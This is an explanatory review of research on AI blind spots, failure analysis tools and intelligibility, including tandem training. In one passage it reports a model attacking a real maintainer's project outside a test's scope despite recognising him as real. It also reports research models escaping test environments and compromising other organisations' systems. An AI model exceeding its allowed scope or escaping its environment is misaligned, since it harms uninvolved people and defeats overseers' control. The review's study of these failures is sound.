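The method failed without feature selection. In the driving test, trees were green in simulation and red in the real world. The version without selection associated red trees with danger and, because they were everywhere, always gave control to the human. When the researchers also made the human err at random, all the rewards fell, but the learned rule now beat the supposedly best handover, which they had trained with a human who made no random errors. The learned rule left the agent in charge wherever both seemed safe, so the human had fewer chances to make mistakes.

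These results depend on the quality of the available features. Ramakrishnan and colleagues note that if a noisy feature identifies only 30% of ambulances, the method can learn to hand over control for those, but the car stays in control for the other 70%.

### An oracle that is good enough

*Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020), the journal version of the 2018 work, returned to a single agent with an oracle but no longer assumed that the oracle always acts optimally. The new oracle chose at random among the acceptable actions. It still never chose an unacceptable action, which is what matters for safety, so this is a much milder change than using a human with blind spots. The table compares the two oracles in Catcher after 50,000 labels from demonstrations.

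| | Optimal oracle | Merely acceptable oracle |
|---|---|---|
| States labelled correctly by Dawid-Skene | 48% | 93% |
| Reward | 44.9 | −9.7 |
| Share of steps at which the agent asked | 29% | 15% |

The reward fell sharply even though the labels became almost twice as accurate and the classifier improved. The probability that the classifier ranked a random blind spot above a random safe state rose from 0.60, little better than guessing, to 0.96.

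With optimal demonstrations, the oracle and the agent always agreed in the half of the game that matched the simulator. They sometimes differed in other safe states, and the algorithm wrongly grouped these with the blind spots. Accuracy improved with an oracle that varies its actions because it produces some mismatches everywhere, which makes the safe states resemble one another and the real blind spots easier to identify.

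The reward fell because the algorithm now underestimated how common blind spots were. The threshold for asking depends on that estimate, so the agent set it too high and rarely asked. When the researchers supplied the true proportion, the agent trained by the merely acceptable oracle received much more reward than the other agent. Nobody would know that proportion in practice, so they also tried using 33% of the labels for optimal demonstrations, to get a cautious estimate, and 67% for varied ones. This mix did much better than varied demonstrations alone.

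According to the paper's abstract, relaxing the assumptions of an optimal oracle and an optimal simulator policy helped the models perform better. The labelling and the classifier did improve, but with both assumptions relaxed, the reward in Catcher was 17.7, well below the original 44.9.

When an oracle steers the agent away from danger in time, the most dangerous states never get labels. Ramakrishnan and colleagues addressed this in the new version, which estimates where the agent would have gone next and labels those states unacceptable too. In FlappyBird, this brought the reward closer to that of an agent that always asks. The researchers had still not tested the method with human users, whose corrections would arrive late and might therefore be applied to the wrong action.

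### An attack that missing information does not explain

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to attack a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. AISI (2026) reports in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* that no real-world harm resulted. In its reasoning, the model described the people it was targeting as simulated. If it could not tell a real person from a character in a test, the incident would fit the 2018 definition of a blind spot, in which two situations look the same to an agent but an action is acceptable in only one of them. AISI does not make this comparison, but one of its experiments is relevant to it.

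Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation without internet access. The model resumed its task from a summary of its earlier work, to which the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. With about four of them, the model answered more often than not, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. With an explicit section telling it not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

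The model distinguished a real target from a simulated one in its answers but not in its actions, so missing information does not explain the failure. A better sensor would not help a car that recognised the ambulance and drove on. A model trained on corrections might still predict the error, because corrections record unacceptable actions whatever their cause.

The agent in the 2019 experiments is a closer match because it also had information that its policy ignored. It ignored ambulances because they had never mattered in training. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect instead that Mythos 5's training favoured completing the task, but they had no details of that training and call their evidence relatively indirect.

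## Explaining when and how AI systems fail, 2017 to 2026

A system that can predict its own failure on a particular case can request help. To repair the system, an engineer also needs to know which conditions produce failures, but overall accuracy shows only how often the system fails. Researchers call the search for these conditions failure analysis. It is harder when a system runs several models in sequence, because each model works on the previous model's output.

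Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied a system of this kind, a program that writes captions for photographs. Horvitz was one of the four authors. The program has three components:

- The visual detector turns an image into a list of words with confidence scores, from a vocabulary of 1,000 words.
- The language model writes 500 likely captions from these words, without access to the image.
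- The reranker chooses the caption that best fits the image.

Any of the three components can cause a bad caption, and fixing one can make the caption worse. In one case, the detector wrongly listed a computer in a photo of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After the list was corrected, the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead.

The researchers therefore paid crowd workers to correct a component's output by hand, ran the rest of the system on the corrected version, and had workers judge the new caption. On 1,000 images, workers found 57.8% of the original captions satisfactory. Corrections to the language model raised this to 59.3%, corrections to the detector to 68.0%, and corrections to the reranker to 73.6%. All the corrections together raised it to 86.9%, at a cost of $1,850. The system's designers had expected the detector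 to matter more than the reranker. These figures are optimistic estimates of what actual repairs would achieve, because engineers may not be able to build components that match the workers' corrections.

### Pandora's four views

Simulated repairs help a designer choose which component to work on, but they do not describe the images on which the system fails. In *Towards Accountable AI*, Nushi, Kamar and Horvitz (2018) reused the workers' data to build Pandora, a set of tools that describes those images. They counted a caption as a failure if most workers would not accept it as a description for a visually impaired person. Pandora analyses failures in four ways, which the paper calls views.

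| | Data from crowd workers | Data from the system |
|---|---|---|
| Content: when does the system fail? | objects and activities that workers think the caption should mention | objects and activities that the detector lists |
| Components: how does it fail? | quality of each component's output, such as the share of the detector's words that are right | confidence scores of each component |

Views based on crowd data need people to examine every image. The system's own data are available for each new image without that work, so they could support warnings while the system is in use.

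Pandora first groups images with similar lists of objects, using hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the closest groups. This lets a designer easily combine related groups such as snowboarding and skiing. Pandora then trains a decision tree within each cluster, which uses a series of questions about an image's features to predict whether the caption will be satisfactory. In a baseball cluster based on the detector's words, one question is whether the detector listed a kite. If it did, the caption is wrong most of the time. If it listed no kite and fewer than 12 objects, the caption is usually good.

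A designer can also look at the images behind each branch. In the kitchen cluster, captions often failed when someone in the photo was standing. Nushi and colleagues compared these captions with human-written ones and found that people preferred a more specific activity, such as cooking.

A tree tends to leave out a feature that overlaps with an earlier question, even if the feature is a good predictor by itself. Pandora therefore also ranks all the features by mutual information:

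mutual information = entropy of the outcome − average entropy once the feature is known

Suppose 50 of 100 captions fail, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. The detector lists a certain word for 20 of the images. Captions fail for 18 of those 20 images and for 32 of the other 80. The average entropy is then 0.2 × 0.469 + 0.8 × 0.971 = 0.87 bits, so knowing whether the detector lists the word provides 0.13 bits of information about failure.

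One of the highest-ranked words was "cat". The detector listed a cat for 20% of the images, but only 3.8% contained one, so at least four in five of these detections were wrong. The word is therefore a useful sign that the detector has misread the image, and it does not depend on a confidence score.

### How well the trees predicted failure

The 1,000 images formed 30 clusters, and the paper gives results for ten of them. The table shows the results for five of these, using crowd data. The added column gives the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome.

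| Cluster | Satisfactory captions | Always guessing the commoner outcome | Tree on content | Tree on components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 45.5% | 54.5% | 67.5% | 84.2% |
| Kitchen | 58.6% | 58.6% | 76.7% | 70.0% |
| Snowboard | 75.0% | 75.0% | 95.0% | 85.0% |
| Trains | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.5% | 83.3% |
| Vegetables | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All images, one tree per cluster | 57.8% | at least 57.8% | 75.6% | 74.7% |
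| All images, a single tree | 57.8% | 57.8% | 59.7% | 71.1% |

A single decision tree based on content predicts failures barely better than a constant guess. Using a separate tree for each cluster works much better, but part of the gain comes from the clustering, since a cluster's success rate alone is enough to guess well. Averaged over the ten published clusters, guesses based on that rate are right 71% of the time, and the content trees are right 81% of the time. The content tree adds nothing in the trains cluster, and the vegetables cluster has no failures to predict.

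The clusters are also small, with 33 images on average. Nushi and colleagues held back a fifth of each cluster at a time for testing, so they trained a typical tree on about 27 images. If the "man" cluster is of average size, its satisfaction rate has a standard error of almost 9 percentage points, so its 12-point shortfall against the overall rate could easily be due to chance, especially among 30 clusters.

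With data from the system, the separate trees were right 78.6% of the time on content and 78.0% on components. Nushi and colleagues conclude that systems might be able to predict their own failures in real time. The two kinds of data also produced different clusters. Workers approved 80% of the captions in the baseball cluster based on crowd data, but only 62.8% in the one based on the detector's words, which suggests that the detector often lists baseball words for images of something else.

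In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) object that Pandora depends on its clustering algorithm to find meaningful groups. They instead collect written reports from users about why a model failed, which can describe problems that no test set contains. But this works only if users can understand the input, see the model's output and notice the error.

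### Failure analysis for a single network

Pandora needs components whose outputs people can read, and Nushi and colleagues left systems without them for future work. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (2020), by Singla, Nushi, Horvitz and colleagues, addresses the case of a single neural network that classifies images. Their method, Barlow, also avoids paying people to label the content of each image.

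Barlow gets its features from a second network, which its developers trained to resist small, deliberate changes to an image. The features of such networks tend to correspond to things people recognise. To help a user work out what a feature represents, Barlow displays the images in which the feature is strongest, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it further.

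The method then selects the 20 features with the most mutual information about failure and trains a decision tree at most three questions deep. It judges each resulting group of images by two quantities:

error rate = errors in the group ÷ images in the group

error coverage = errors in the group ÷ all errors

A group with a high error rate but low coverage describes a rare problem, so Barlow looks for groups that are high on both.

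Singla and colleagues applied the method to ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, which got 30.9% of purse images wrong. The error rate was 41.8% on images in which a feature that seemed to represent a buckle was weak, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors. They therefore made up 47% of the purse images, and the error rate on the rest was only 21%. When the classifier labelled a dog a Rhodesian ridgeback, it was wrong 20.9% of the time overall but 31.8% of the time if the dog had no visible collar.

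Like colour in the white dog example, the collar has nothing to do with the breed. However, the features come from the second network, so they describe the images and not necessarily how the classifier works. Singla and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. They also searched the classifier's own training images, because each class had 1,300 of them and only 50 validation images. Such a search would miss cases like the white dog, which are absent from the training data.

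Fourteen machine learning practitioners at Microsoft tried the method on two groups of images each. All could describe the features in at least one group, and ten could in both. Many proposed remedies, such as adding photos of tiger cats without green backgrounds. The researchers did not check whether the descriptions were correct.

Microsoft also offers developers an open-source tool called Error Analysis. Microsoft says it began as a 2018 research project by Microsoft Research and Aether, an internal committee on AI and ethics that Horvitz lists among his advisory roles on his website. Microsoft Research's webinar page *In pursuit of responsible AI* lists both the tool and the Pandora paper as resources. The date and the listing make it likely that the tool grew out of Pandora, but they do not show how much of Pandora's method it kept. The tool works on a single model and does not require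 a system with several components. Microsoft introduced it with a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000.

### Whether people find real failures with such tools

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) criticise the study of Microsoft practitioners for not verifying the practitioners' explanations. Johnson and colleagues verified such explanations in a controlled experiment with two tools for slice discovery, the automatic search for groups of similar cases on which a model makes many errors.

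Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 sets of 20 photos. The sets came from the tools Domino and PlaneSpot or from a random sample of the model's errors, and the students did not know which. For each set, they described the kind of photo in which they thought the model failed to detect an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. The researchers then gathered new photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was at least 20 percentage points below its average for that object.

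| Source of the photos | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. The percentages cover 136 of the 180 descriptions, because the researchers found too few matching photos for the others.

Descriptions that fitted most of the photos were no more likely to be correct. Those that matched at least 15 of the 20 were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools favour errors and leave out similar cases that the model got right. Suppose a model misses 30% of stop signs, whether or not there is snow. It would miss 300 in 1,000 snowy photos, and any 20 of those misses would look like strong evidence that snow is the problem. The three students who saw each set also gave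 equivalent descriptions for only a quarter of the sets from the two tools.

The experiment did not include Pandora or Barlow. They are less prone to this mistake because each branch of their trees includes both successes and failures. But Barlow's users still have to describe a feature in words, and a low value for that feature may not mean "no buckle". *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) describes a tool for checking such guesses. It starts from a user's description and tries to find all the matching examples.

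The user study for a later tool, *HiBug2* (2025), was a less demanding test, in which four practitioners only chose which of two tools they preferred. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), statistical analysis may also miss a type of failure that is rare in the evaluation data. Better tools cannot remove this limit if the data stay the same.

Some newer work gives more detail about causes. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses networks that first predict named concepts, such as a colour or a body part, and then use them to predict a class. This separates errors that begin with a wrongly predicted concept from errors on rare combinations of correctly predicted ones. The white dog would be in the second category, since the model predicts its colour and nose correctly but was never trained on the two together.

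### Horvitz and West's warning

All these methods depend on people being able to interpret what they are shown, and Pandora also requires that people can read what components pass to each other. In June 2026, Horvitz and Robert West of EPFL, a Swiss technical university, argued in a *Science* editorial, *A Narrowing Window to Understand AI*, that the chance to keep AI understandable may not last.

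One reason Horvitz and West give is that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems. Another is that the systems are getting better at modelling people, including their fears, uncertainty and need to belong. TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises their argument as saying that human understanding of AI is shrinking while AI's understanding of humans grows. Horvitz and West call for "sustained efforts to keep AI intelligible". *When the Creation Becomes Opaque* (2026), an essay responding to their editorial, argues that without such efforts people may come to depend on technologies they neither understand nor effectively govern.

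This concern goes beyond blind spots, because a person may be unable to follow a system's reasoning even when its answers are right. For example, *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved the games in ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, while planning in an algebraic shorthand it had invented.

In a later *Science* article, *Who checks what AI can do?*, Thorsten Holz emphasises a different obstacle. Holz discusses disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered or verified what happened. Making the models' reasoning more intelligible would not solve this problem, because outsiders would still need access to that reasoning.

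### Tandem training

Horvitz's website describes one of his own projects with West as "a push for interpretability". In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025), including Kamar and Horvitz, propose a practical definition of intelligibility. A strong model's reasoning is intelligible to a weaker model if the weaker one can take over at random points without causing the task to fail. Training then works as follows:

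1. The strong model, called the senior, and the weaker one, the junior, write a solution together. At each new word, a coin toss decides which of them continues.
2. A program checks the final answer.
3. If the answer is right, an update makes the senior more likely to produce such text. The junior never changes.

The researchers do not have to specify what clear reasoning looks like, because the senior earns rewards only for text that the junior can continue successfully.

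The researchers tested the method on school mathematics problems with versions of Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023. The senior had learned to repeat its calculations inside double angle brackets, a notation that the junior did not use. It did this in 99% of its answers before tandem training and in none after 20 updates. Working alone, it then solved 33% of the problems, down from 39% but still more than the junior's 24%. When they gave the senior the same training without a junior, the notation stayed at 99% and accuracy fell from 40% to 34%. Training with the junior therefore caused the change in notation, but probably not the loss of accuracy. In other tests, the junior worked in German, French, Bulgarian or Serbian, and the senior switched from English to that language within 80 updates.

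Making a difficult argument easy to follow is much harder than dropping a notation. Jiao and colleagues, who include West and Anderson but not Horvitz, tried a harder test with Qwen3-4B on competition mathematics. The junior model was a copy of the senior model made before training. They compared tandem training with ordinary reinforcement learning by measuring how many problems the senior solved in at least one of four attempts, first alone and then taking turns with the junior at each step of reasoning.

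| Training | Senior alone | Senior with junior | Share of solo performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| Tandem | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The solo and joint results have standard errors of a little over 2 percentage points, about the size of the gap between the two methods when the junior takes part. But both seniors were tested on the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise than it would be with those standard errors alone, and tandem training scored higher on all four sets of problems. With a simpler alternative, a strong penalty for departing from the junior's word choices, the senior kept 98.0% of its solo performance when the junior took part, but that solo performance fell to 50.2%.

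Jiao and colleagues caution that joint success does not prove that the junior understands the senior, since the junior may correct the senior's errors or work out part of the solution independently. The test also does not measure whether the junior would notice a confident mistake, which a human supervisor would need to do. Neither study used people as partners. Jiao and colleagues suggest training with juniors that match particular levels of human skill, but no general-purpose language models are yet calibrated this way.
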